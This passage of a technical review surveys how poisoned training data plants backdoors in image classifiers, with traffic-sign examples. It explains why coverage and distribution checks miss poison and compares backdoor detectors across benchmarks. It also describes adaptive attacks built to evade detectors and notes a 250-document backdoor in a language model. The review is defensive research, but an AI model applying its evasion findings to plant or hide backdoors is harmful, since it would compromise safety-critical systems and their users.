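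Poison can change this distance only slightly. If an attacker replaces a share *r* of the samples, the rest stay as they were, so the distance to any target changes by at most *r*, however strange the new samples are.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | Largest possible change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled stop signs | 52 of 52,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| FLIP | 1,500 of 50,000 | 3% | 0.03 |
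| Backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model | 250 documents | 0.00016% | 0.0000016 |

Random sampling changes the class mix more than the 52 relabelled stop signs do. If a developer drew 52,000 images at random from a source with 43 equally common signs, the sample's class mix would typically differ from the source's by about 0.011, eleven times the most that the 52 images could add. The typical difference grows with finer categories, reaching about 0.07 for 1,728 equally common combinations of weather, light and damage.

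Distances computed from image features have the same limitation. Maximum mean discrepancy, for example, compares the average features of two datasets, and poison shifts an average in proportion to its share of the data. Some other measures react more strongly to rare events. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the dataset contains a category with zero probability in the target distribution, so even a single stickered sign could trigger an alarm. But engineers would have to record stickers as a category and assume, falsely, that they never occur on real roads.

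### Coverage of operating conditions

Coverage is the share of required cases that appear in the dataset at least a set number of times. In Hawkins's example, requirement DR5 calls for every viable combination of six features with three or four levels each, which is more than the dataset can supply. Pairwise coverage is a weaker requirement under which every pair of levels from different features, such as heavy rain and darkness, must appear together at least once, whatever the other four features are. Triple coverage applies the same rule to three features at a time.

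| What must appear | Combinations per class | Combinations for 43 classes | Average images per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 183 | 7,869 | 99 |
| Every triple of levels | 847 | 36,421 | 29 |
| Every combination of all six | 1,728 | 74,304 | 0.7 |

These figures include combinations that are not viable. The averages assume that the images are spread evenly, and each image counts towards 15 pairs and 20 triples. Pairwise coverage is therefore realistic for this dataset, but coverage of all six features is not. Even if no two images shared a combination, the 52,000 images would fill only 70% of the cells. If they were distributed at random, they would fill about half.

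Poisoned data can even raise the coverage score, because a stickered sign can pass for one with minor damage. If an attacker labels 52 images of stickered stop signs as "speed limit", each taken in different weather and light, the images could fill 52 empty cells for speed-limit signs and raise coverage of all six features by 0.07 percentage points.

Adding a sample can never lower a coverage score, because the score depends on whether required cases are present. No amount of poison can therefore make a dataset fail a coverage check it would otherwise pass, unless the attacker also removes or relabels samples that the check needs. To exclude poison, the developer would have to require that nothing outside the list of required cases appears. Road images could not meet that requirement, because they contain too many details to list, such as graffiti, bird droppings and advertising.

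An attacker can also add a whole class that the task does not require. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe poison made of images from such a class, all labelled as one of the known classes. The model then learns to treat the unknown class as a variety of the known one, which could let a stranger through an access-control system. In the traffic-sign example, an attacker might label a sign used only in Germany as a British speed limit. The developer's search for irrelevant German signs would find these images if someone looked at them, but not if software filtered by class label.

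Coverage would be useful if the developer listed the trigger as a seventh feature, but a developer cannot list every possible trigger. Researchers have used squares, flowers, faint waves and people with umbrellas. If yellow stickers were listed, the report would show 52 stickered signs in the speed-limit class and none in the other classes. That pattern is suspicious in itself, and a developer who filled the gaps would add stickered stop signs with the correct label, which would work against the backdoor.

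### What MLEAP tested

EASA, the European aviation regulator, commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting its requirements. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA (2024) reports in slides from July that the project found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing.

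Its aviation datasets included images of dents and lightning-strike damage on aircraft, and tables of manoeuvres for avoiding collisions between drones. The table below gives the main results. "Augmented" images are altered copies that developers add to enlarge a dataset.

| Method | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | A plot of the data along their main directions of variation | Augmented damage images made the plot denser but narrowed its spread |
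| Graph-based coverage | Combinations of categories that are missing | Useful for completeness with few variables, but dependent on the chosen threshold |
| Entropy | How much information the images in each class contain | A coarse starting point, since a class may differ only because it is harder |
| Sample similarity | Distances between samples in a network's features | None of four types of speech features captured meaning |
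| Cleanlab | Label errors, outliers and near-duplicates | Useful for classification, but it needs a mature model and human review |
| Neuron coverage | Which parts of a network the data activate | Augmentation made no difference to the pattern |
| Feature-space measures | Class balance, clustering and confusion between classes | Clear boundaries between classes for handwritten digits, but none for aircraft dents |
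| Completeness ratios | Missing values in tables | Not tried on the aviation data |
| Risk-based review | An expert's assessment of possible bias | Easy to apply to any data, but too general without experts |

In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found the results encouraging but concluded that all the methods gave "fuzzy" information and required rigorous expert analysis. According to the full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), "almost no dedicated tools exist" for completeness and representativeness. The basic reason it gives is that an objective estimate requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the system will encounter. A developer who doesn't know precisely how common foggy stop signs are on real roads cannot tell whether a few dozen extra ones in the training data are too many.

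These tests concerned ordinary gaps and imbalances, so we can only infer how they apply to poisoning. Cleanlab is the most likely to flag something useful because it looks at individual samples. In 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it reported 2,602 outliers, 722 near-duplicates and 120 label errors, leaving a reviewer up to 3,444 images to inspect in a dataset with no known attack. A few dozen poisoned images could be hard to recognise among them. The neuron-coverage result also suggests that the quantity of data is a poor guide to its influence on the model. EASA's slides interpret the result to mean that the model did not learn from the added images, whereas a small number of samples can be enough to create a backdoor.

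Balance measures are more sensitive to added images in small classes. The training set for aircraft damage contained 3,659 images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. An attacker who added 52 images to the lightning class would almost triple its size, whereas adding them to the dent class would enlarge it by 1.4%.

### Corrections that amplify poison

Developers usually correct a coverage gap by adding copies of scarce samples or giving them more weight. The full MLEAP report describes this as a necessary trade-off, because amplifying rare cases makes the dataset less representative but the model needs it to learn them. If software makes up for a lack of rainy images by drawing rain on existing ones, the copies of poisoned images keep their stickers and wrong labels. Two rainy copies of each image would turn 52 poisoned images into 156 without further work by the attacker.

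Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested a more selective kind of amplification. Some training methods try to improve accuracy on rare groups without knowing which samples belong to them. Just Train Twice does this by training a first model, then repeating the samples it misclassifies many times when training a second, on the assumption that those samples probably belong to rare groups. The researchers used it on photographs of birds and of celebrities, with dirty-label backdoor poison in 1% of the images.

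In the bird photographs, the method selected 98.5% of the poisoned images for repetition, compared with 94.6% of the rarest genuine group (water birds on land) and 5.0% of the common groups. The attack success rate was 20.4%, but it fell to 0.5% when the researchers left the poison in the dataset and prevented the method from repeating it. In the celebrity photographs, which included about 1,600 poisoned images, the success rate was 97.7% when the method could repeat the poison and 0.3% when it could not. Repetition therefore accounted for almost all of the attack's success. By contrast, defences that delete isolated samples removed rare genuine ones.

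These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models learn backdoor samples faster than clean ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of poison, which was 1% in their experiments and 10% in the earlier ones. A model has little opportunity to learn a trigger it rarely sees, so a few poisoned samples can look as difficult as genuine rare cases. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poisoned samples have a higher loss than any genuine group, so no loss threshold can keep the rare group and exclude the poison.

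A developer who amplifies samples according to recorded conditions, such as "heavy rain", would not favour poison in this way. The risk is greatest where software chooses the rare samples by their difficulty. Checking the chosen samples by hand before repeating them would catch dirty-label poison, and would take far less work than checking the whole dataset.

### Random and independent test sets

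A random split of poisoned data slightly favours a backdoored model, because some of the wrongly labelled examples end up in the test set. In Hawkins's example, about 10 of the 52 poisoned images would be in the internal test set of 10,400. The chance that none would be there is about one in 100,000.

If the test measured plain accuracy, those ten labels would give the backdoored model an advantage of only 0.1 percentage points. Two equally good models could easily differ by more than that, since the random error on a test of this size is about 0.2 points for a model that is 95% accurate. The developer would therefore have no reason to suspect either model.

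An independently collected test set removes this bias but still lacks the trigger. The verification team in Hawkins's example adds images at the extremes of the listed conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. These images measure how well the model handles dirt, leaves and shadows. They give little evidence of how it responds to a yellow square, because the model has learned to associate the "speed limit" label with that pattern and not with obscured signs in general. A few images of stop signs with the right sticker would be enough to reveal a strong backdoor if the team reported the results for those images separately.

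Developers could also split the data by source. If all 52 poisoned images came from one supplier, a model trained only on the other suppliers' images would have no examples of the sticker paired with the wrong label. It should therefore classify the 52 images as stop signs, contradicting their labels in the same way each time. Repeating this for every supplier would avoid the main weakness of ordinary cross-validation, which leaves part of the poison in every training set. It would require reliable records of where each image came from, and it would fail against clean-label poison or an attacker who works through several suppliers.

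### Subpopulation attacks and finer slices

Some attacks need no trigger because they target a group of ordinary inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that make a model fail on one such group, for example faces of a certain age, while its accuracy on everything else stays about the same. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these attacks between availability attacks and targeted attacks.

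The attacker chooses a group and adds samples that resemble it but have a wrong label, without needing to see the victim's training data. Jagielski and colleagues defined groups either by recorded attributes or by clustering images by a neural network's features. *Target damage* is the resulting increase in the error rate within the chosen group, and *collateral damage* is the increase outside it.

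Adding 126 images (0.5%) to 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images caused target damage of 74 percentage points in the worst-affected group. Adding 29 images (0.4%) to a set of 7,000 face photographs caused target damage of 50 points. Average collateral damage for the five worst-affected groups was 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on the faces. These groups were the most vulnerable of about a hundred, so the results show what an attacker who can choose the group might achieve. When the attacker formed the groups using a different type of network from the victim's, damage on CIFAR-10 was only about 16 points.

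Checking smaller groups within the data makes the poisoning easier to detect. The 126 images are a negligible addition to the whole dataset, but they roughly double the number of genuine members in the group. The effect is even clearer on a clean test set. In a test of 10,000 images, a group of this size would have about 50 members. If an unpoisoned model misclassified seven of them, the poisoned one would misclassify about 44. These extra errors would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.4 points, but they would be obvious in the group's own accuracy.

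The difficulty is choosing the slices. Hawkins's example has 10,400 internal test images and 74,304 combinations, an average of 0.14 images per combination, which is too few to measure anything. Slicing by two features at a time is feasible. The test set has about 240 images of an average class, so each of the 16 combinations of rain and fog would have about 15. A 74-point increase in the error rate would mean about 11 more errors among those 15.

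The group an attacker targets may not match any combination of recorded attributes. In the experiments, groups formed by clustering were nearly always easier to attack than groups defined by attributes. On an income-prediction dataset, the worst-case damage to a clustered group was 67 points with twice as many poisoned samples as group members, compared with 25 points for a group defined by attributes. A developer could cluster the test data the same way and examine each cluster. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability differed widely between groups on the same dataset, even with stronger attacks. A developer with limited time could therefore start with the groups that are easiest to attack.

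Automatic cleaning was less dependable. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model and discards the samples with the highest loss. On the face photographs, it reduced the damage to one group from 48 points to below zero but increased the damage to another from 24 points to 26. They illustrate the cause with an artificial group of 20 genuine samples and 30 poisoned ones. The model learns the wrong label because it is more common, so the genuine samples have the higher loss and TRIM removes them. Activation clustering, a backdoor detector that groups samples by a network's internal responses, found all the poisoned photographs but also removed a quarter of the training set, and it reduced the damage only from 22 points to 19.

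Jagielski and colleagues also prove a theoretical limit for learning algorithms that decide the label for each group from that group's own samples. For a dataset of *n* samples and *k* groups, some attack with at most *n*/*k* samples prevents such an algorithm from reliably returning the model it would have learned from clean data. With 52,000 images and 100 groups, that is 520 images. When a group has as many wrong labels as right ones, the data do not show which are right. The theorem covers only defences without human input, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might get around it. Building such a set requires knowing which groups an attacker might choose.

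A backdoor creates a group of inputs that is missing from clean validation data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes triggered inputs as a subpopulation that the adversary constructs, and warns that they may overlap substantially with clean inputs, so a general check for unfamiliar inputs may not find them. To measure accuracy on this group, a developer must add the trigger to some test images, which requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

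## Detection methods designed to find backdoors in a training set

Engineers can count classes and measure coverage before anyone trains a model, but to use methods designed to find backdoors, the developer must first train a model on the suspect data so that it learns any backdoor in the data. The developer then looks for traces of the poison in the model's internal features or its behaviour during training.

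A backdoored model reaches the same answer in two ways, which should leave a trace. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the number on it, and a stickered stop sign "speed limit" because of the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, found this difference in the network's activations, which are the outputs of its inner layers. They poisoned 10% of each class in a dataset of handwritten digits, then used software to sort each class into two groups. Sorting by activations gave an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for sorting by raw pixels. F1 combines the share of the poison found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

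### Activation clustering

The method that Chen and colleagues introduced has five steps:

1. The developer trains a network on the untrusted data.
2. Software runs every training image through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before classification.
3. For each class, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per image.
4. An algorithm called *k*-means divides each class into two clusters of similar images.
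5. The developer decides whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because *k*-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. One compares the sizes of the clusters, since poison should form a small cluster while clean classes tend to split more evenly. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. In the third, *exclusionary reclassification*, the developer trains a new model without the suspect cluster and has it classify that cluster:

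score = images assigned to their own label / images assigned to the most common other class

A score below 1 indicates that the cluster is poisoned. For example, if the cluster consists of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", a model trained without them should classify most of them as stop signs.

Chen and colleagues tried all three on LISA, a set of US traffic signs cut from video frames. They added a Post-it-like trigger to images of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". In another experiment, they poisoned the warning class with both stop signs and speed-limit signs.

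| Class | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, clean | 37% | 0.11 | 3.54 |
| Speed limit, 15% poisoned | 15% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Warning, clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |
| Warning, 30% poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |

The clusters separated poisoned from clean signs perfectly. Of the three tests, the silhouette score was almost useless on these signs, and reclassification gave the clearest result. Reclassification also takes the most computation, because it requires training another model for each suspect cluster. Cluster size is quick to check but can be misleading. The detector for medical images in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) flags a cluster if it holds at most 35% of its class. That limit would have flagged both poisoned classes in the table, but also a clean class of handwritten 4s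 that split 30 to 70 in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

The method also makes human review easier. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer a mosaic of each cluster. In their example, the reviewer can quickly see that a cluster labeled as speed limit signs contains stop signs with notes on them. The developer can then correct the labels and continue training. On the digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset when training from scratch.

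The traffic-sign results apply only to large amounts of poison, and other attacks need much less. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the target class, so they tested detection at 15% and above.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image separately instead of forming clusters. They also start by training a network on the suspect data and recording its features, R(xᵢ), for every image in a class. They then subtract the class average R̄ and find the direction *v* in which the remaining differences are largest. In mathematical terms, *v* is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are R(xᵢ) − R̄. The score of image *i* is

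τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The score is the squared distance between the image and the class average, measured only along *v*, whereas an ordinary distance rule combines all directions. If the poisoned images all deviate the same way, they increase the class's spread in that direction, and *v* is likely to point towards them. An image 12 units from the average along *v* scores 144, while a typical clean image 1 unit away scores 1.

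The developer sets an upper limit on how many poisoned images to expect, removes 1.5 times that number from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In many runs no poison remained. In the worst case they list, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied.

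Removing the same number of images from every class deletes many clean images unnecessarily when only one class is poisoned. A developer who expects at most 250 poisoned images deletes 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750, of which at least 3,500 are clean. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, expecting at most 52 would mean deleting 78 images from each of 43 classes, or about 6% of the dataset. In a clean class, the direction of greatest variation could be a feature such as visibility, so the deleted images might be the foggy signs.

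### Why small amounts of poison are hard to separate

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which spectral scores are certain to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of one class, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much the features of either group, clean or poisoned, vary in any direction. The two groups are *spectrally separable* if some cut-off along *v* leaves less than a share ε of the clean samples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it. This holds whenever

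‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the two μ are the average features of each group. Taking square roots gives the distance between the averages that guarantees separation:

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 77.5σ |

The required distance grows because a few samples hardly affect the variance of a whole class. Poison at a distance *d* adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. At a distance of 11σ, 5% of poison adds about 5.7σ², well above the natural variance of at most σ². But 0.1% of poison adds only 0.12σ² at that distance, so *v* will probably follow some ordinary difference between the images instead.

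The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a detector may succeed at smaller distances. Tran and colleagues call the constant somewhat arbitrary, and their finite-sample version uses 10 instead of 6, which raises the distance at 0.1% poison to 100σ. The figures are therefore most useful for showing how quickly detection gets harder as the share of poison falls.

This share is measured within a single class, which helps the defender when the dataset is small. In the traffic-sign example, 52 relabelled stop signs are 0.1% of the dataset but about 4% of the speed-limit class, so a distance of 12σ is enough. In a class of 52,000 images, the same 52 would be 0.1%. Some attacks need roughly the same number of poisoned samples regardless of dataset size, so collecting more data can make the poison harder to find without making it less effective.

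### What SPECTRE and SCAn add

Spectral signatures can fail when a class varies widely for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Suppose the features of a class have a standard deviation of 10 in the direction that reflects lighting and 1 in every other direction. Poisoned examples make up 4% of the class and lie 12 units from the mean of the clean examples in one of the other directions. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 6.5, but the variance due to lighting is 100, so the score measures lighting instead of the poison.

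SPECTRE addresses this by *whitening* the features, which rescales them so that normal variation is equally large in every direction. Lighting then has a variance of 1, and the poisoned direction has the largest variance, 6.5. Because the class may already contain poison, SPECTRE estimates its normal variation with statistics that a minority of unusual samples cannot distort much. It also scores each class and removes samples only from the class with the highest score, which avoids most of the needless deletions.

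SCAn uses information from the other classes. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says the method divides an image's features into a part that identifies the class and a part that captures variation within it, and assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. For example, stop signs and speed-limit signs both appear in sun and shade, so both classes help SCAn estimate how lighting changes the features. If two groups with different identities fit a class's features much better than one group does, SCAn treats the class as contaminated.

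### Attacks that mix poisoned and clean features

All four methods depend on *latent separability*, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples form separate groups in the network's features. This assumption failed early on for some attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to examine. The method still found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that the features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

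Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, then designed two adaptive attacks against that assumption. Their poison makes the model rely on the ordinary content of each image as well as the trigger, so the features of poisoned and clean images mix. The table shows how much of the poison each detector removed from CIFAR-10 when the attacker mislabelled 150 images (0.3%).

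| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a fixed patch) | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blend (an image mixed into the whole picture) | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Dynamic (a pattern that varies with the image) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| ISSBA (a hidden pattern specific to each image) | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
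| TaCT (affects only one class of input) | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive blend | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from every ordinary attack, and after retraining those attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time. It was almost useless against the adaptive attacks. The adaptive patch attack succeeded on 97.5% of triggered images without a defence and on 94.8% after SPECTRE. The test favoured the detectors, because Qi and colleagues trained one model with altered copies of the images and one without, then reported the result from whichever gave the better defence.

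The adaptive blend attack succeeded less often than the ordinary version, on 76.5% of triggered images compared with 89.0%. Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images, because the model then learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to use a moderate amount of poison.

In the same study, the detectors performed very differently on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training set for the two patch attacks and 0.3% for the others.

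| Attack on traffic signs | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Blend | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Dynamic | 96.2% | 75.9% | 84.8% | 0% |
| TaCT | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive blend | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive patch | 74.4% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |

SPECTRE was the best detector on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, it missed every attack except BadNets. This is possibly because SPECTRE removes samples from only one class, so it finds nothing if it picks the wrong one, and GTSRB has 43 classes of very different sizes. Spectral signatures did best on GTSRB but deleted between 18% and 25% of the clean images, because the method removes samples from every class.

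Other defences also work less well when few samples are poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates the samples that a model learns fastest, performed well at a poison rate of 10%. But with 150 poisoned images, only 4.2% of the samples it isolated were poisoned under the BadNets attack, and none were poisoned under either adaptive attack.

### Confusion training, ASSET and Meta-Sift

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier detectors failed because they were passive. The defender trained a model in the usual way and hoped that the poison would leave a trace, although the attacker could influence whether it did. Because the defender controls the training, they can instead arrange it so that the model behaves differently on poisoned and clean samples.

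*Confusion training* uses a small set of trusted clean images. The developer gives these images random labels and trains a model on them together with the suspect data, giving the randomly labeled images much more weight. A picture of a stop sign might have the label "yield" in one batch and "warning" in another, so the model cannot learn what stop signs look like. None of the trusted images contains the attacker's trigger, a sticker, so the model can still learn to link the sticker to "speed limit". After training, the model misclassifies most clean samples but still assigns the poisoned ones to the attacker's class. The developer flags the samples whose labels in the training set match the model's predictions.

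Confusion training flags samples as suspicious when the model agrees with their labels, whereas confident learning uses such agreement as evidence that a label is correct. Qi and colleagues report that confusion training outperformed 14 other defences in tests with 14 attacks on four datasets, including GTSRB. The method needed between 250 and 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10.

ASSET also changes the training, using a small set of trusted clean data. It trains a model to reduce the loss on this set while increasing the loss on the suspect dataset. The two effects roughly cancel out for clean samples in the suspect dataset, because they resemble the trusted ones. Poisoned samples have no counterpart in the trusted set, so their loss rises, which reveals them.

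A developer without a trusted set can try to extract one from the suspect data. Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part performs badly on the other, as would happen if one part were clean and the other contained the poison. Qi and colleagues mention this approach as a possible source of clean images for other detectors. Meta-Sift did poorly as a filter in the test by Han and colleagues, but extracting a small clean set is easier than finding all the poison, because a developer who needs only 300 clean images can leave out every doubtful one.

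At very low poison rates, even random selection often produces a clean subset. A random sample of 300 images has a 74% chance of containing no poison if 0.1% of the data are poisoned, but only a 5% chance if 1% are. A person can also check 300 images by eye, although clean-label poison may remain.

### Recall and false positives in recent benchmarks

Two standard measures for comparing detectors are *recall*, the share of poisoned samples flagged, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of clean samples flagged. Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on up to twelve attacks, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The table shows average recall followed by average false-positive rate for four of the detectors.

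| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Lowest recall on any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 17.2% |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 0% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 98.2% |

The researchers gave SPECTRE the poisoned class and the number of poisoned samples, information that no real defender has. Results for SCAn and confusion training were nearly all or nothing, which their averages conceal. On CIFAR-10, confusion training found at least 82% of the poison for ten attacks and none for the other two. SCAn found at least 90% for five attacks and failed to identify the poisoned class for the other seven. A developer who faces one unknown attack cannot rely on an average recall of 80%, because the actual recall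 may be zero.

Yang and colleagues propose SCR, which uses 30 trusted images from each class. It approximates each suspect image's features with a weighted average of the features of the trusted images in its class. It then subtracts this approximation, which removes most of the ordinary variation, and checks whether many of the remainders in a class point in the same direction. SCR filters only the classes where this alignment is unusually strong. Without that restriction, the false-positive rate rose from 2% or less to between 47% and 63%. SCR flagged nothing on unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

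Filtering with SCR and retraining reduced the average attack success rate to below 1% on all three datasets. Randomly removing the same number of images from each class left it at 60% or more. These are the best results in the comparison, but they come from the method's own developers. The evaluation also covers only attacks with a single target class. If an attacker poisoned many classes, no single class would stand out. SCR found at least 98.6% of the poisoned images in the adaptive blend attack, one of the twelve tested, but that attack was designed to evade older detectors.

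Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when poison is rare. In a set of 52,000 traffic-sign images, 52 of them poisoned, a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 570 images, about one in eleven of them poisoned. A human reviewer could check that many, but a developer who deleted them all without looking would lose about 520 good images.

### Detection in unbalanced datasets

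CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have classes of equal size, which is unusual outside research. *RPP* describes tests of 12 existing detectors on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was larger than each of the other nine. The attacker relabelled images from the smaller classes as the largest class. The table shows average results for ten attacks, each of which had a success rate above 90% without a defence.

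| Detector | Recall / false positives, largest class 2 times the smallest | Recall / false positives, largest class 100 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 43% / 6% | 24% / 8% |
| Activation clustering | 37% / 18% | 15% / 2% |
| Confusion training | 75% / 13% | 4% / 6% |
| ASSET | 62% / 26% | 8% / 6% |
| RPP | 91% / 11% | 71% / 13% |

Detectors that rely on statistics for a whole class or dataset deteriorated most, because the large class dominates those statistics and the small classes have too few samples for a reliable estimate. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where data can be even more imbalanced than in the right-hand column. The aircraft-damage data that EASA's contractors tested had about 130 images of dents for every image of a lightning strike.

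RPP, the method introduced in the same paper, adds random noise to one image at a time and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger is designed to determine the answer reliably, so predictions for poisoned images tend to stay the same, while those for clean images shift. About 100 trusted images are enough to set the threshold for flagging an image, but the false-positive rate is high, at 11% to 13%. In an adaptive test, the attacker used a weaker trigger and raised the poison rate to 10% to compensate. RPP's recall was 99.7% on balanced data but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

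Results for the same detector also vary between studies. Spectral signatures removed 98% of BadNets poison in a balanced test by Qi and colleagues but 56% in a mildly unbalanced test in *RPP*. The two tests also used different networks, triggers and settings, so a published recall is at best a rough guide to performance on a new dataset.

### Trusted data and computing requirements

Every method in this table requires at least one model trained on the suspect data. The third column lists the work beyond that.

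| Method | Trusted data or prior knowledge | Further computing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | None | Clustering for each class, and another training run for each cluster tested by reclassification |
| Spectral signatures | An upper limit on the amount of poison | One matrix calculation for each class |
| SPECTRE | An estimate of the amount of poison | Robust estimates of variation, then whitening |
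| SCAn | 30 clean images per class in the test by Yang and colleagues | Fitting a statistical model to all classes |
| Confusion training | 250 to 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 | Specially designed training with random labels |
| ASSET | A small clean set | Specially designed training with opposing aims |
| SCR | 30 clean images per class | A small optimisation for each image |
| RPP | About 100 clean images | Several predictions for each image |

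Researchers rarely report running times in a comparable form. In one exception, Qi and colleagues found that SCAn had not finished after two hours on a network with 1,280 features per image, so they compressed the features to 128. For a dataset the size of Hawkins's example, none of the methods should be prohibitively slow, except perhaps reclassification if a developer applied it to all 43 classes.

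The methods can be used on other types of data, but this requires new tests. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of computer code. Every attack it examined succeeded completely, even at a poison rate of 1%. Researchers have also built detectors for image-text data, such as the one in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*.

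### Adding a detector to dataset verification

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are the easiest methods to add. A safety team already trains a model on the data, so it can save the activations from the last hidden layer and calculate both scores without any trusted images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* combines them by flagging an image only if it belongs to a small cluster and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. A reviewer can then look at the flagged images side by side, which makes a repeated sticker much easier to notice than in a random sample. This process would probably catch a simple attack like BadNets, which both methods detected almost completely in the traffic-sign test. It would also find groups of images with accidental labelling errors, so it is useful even if nobody has attacked the dataset.

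If the team has trusted images, it can add confusion training or SCR. At 30 images per class, 43 types of sign require 1,290 trusted images. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders take their own photographs or use a trustworthy source. The team should keep these images separate from the independent verification set. The trusted images should include signs in fog, rain and darkness, because SCR's recall fell when it had too few trusted images per class to cover the normal variation within a class.

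The team should also test the detector on its own data. To do this, the team can add a known trigger to some images in an isolated copy of the dataset, confirm that a model trained on the copy learns the backdoor, and count how many of the altered images the detector flags. Repeating the test with different triggers, numbers of altered images and target classes would show, for example, whether SPECTRE fails on the team's traffic signs as it did on GTSRB. The altered copy must never enter the real training data.

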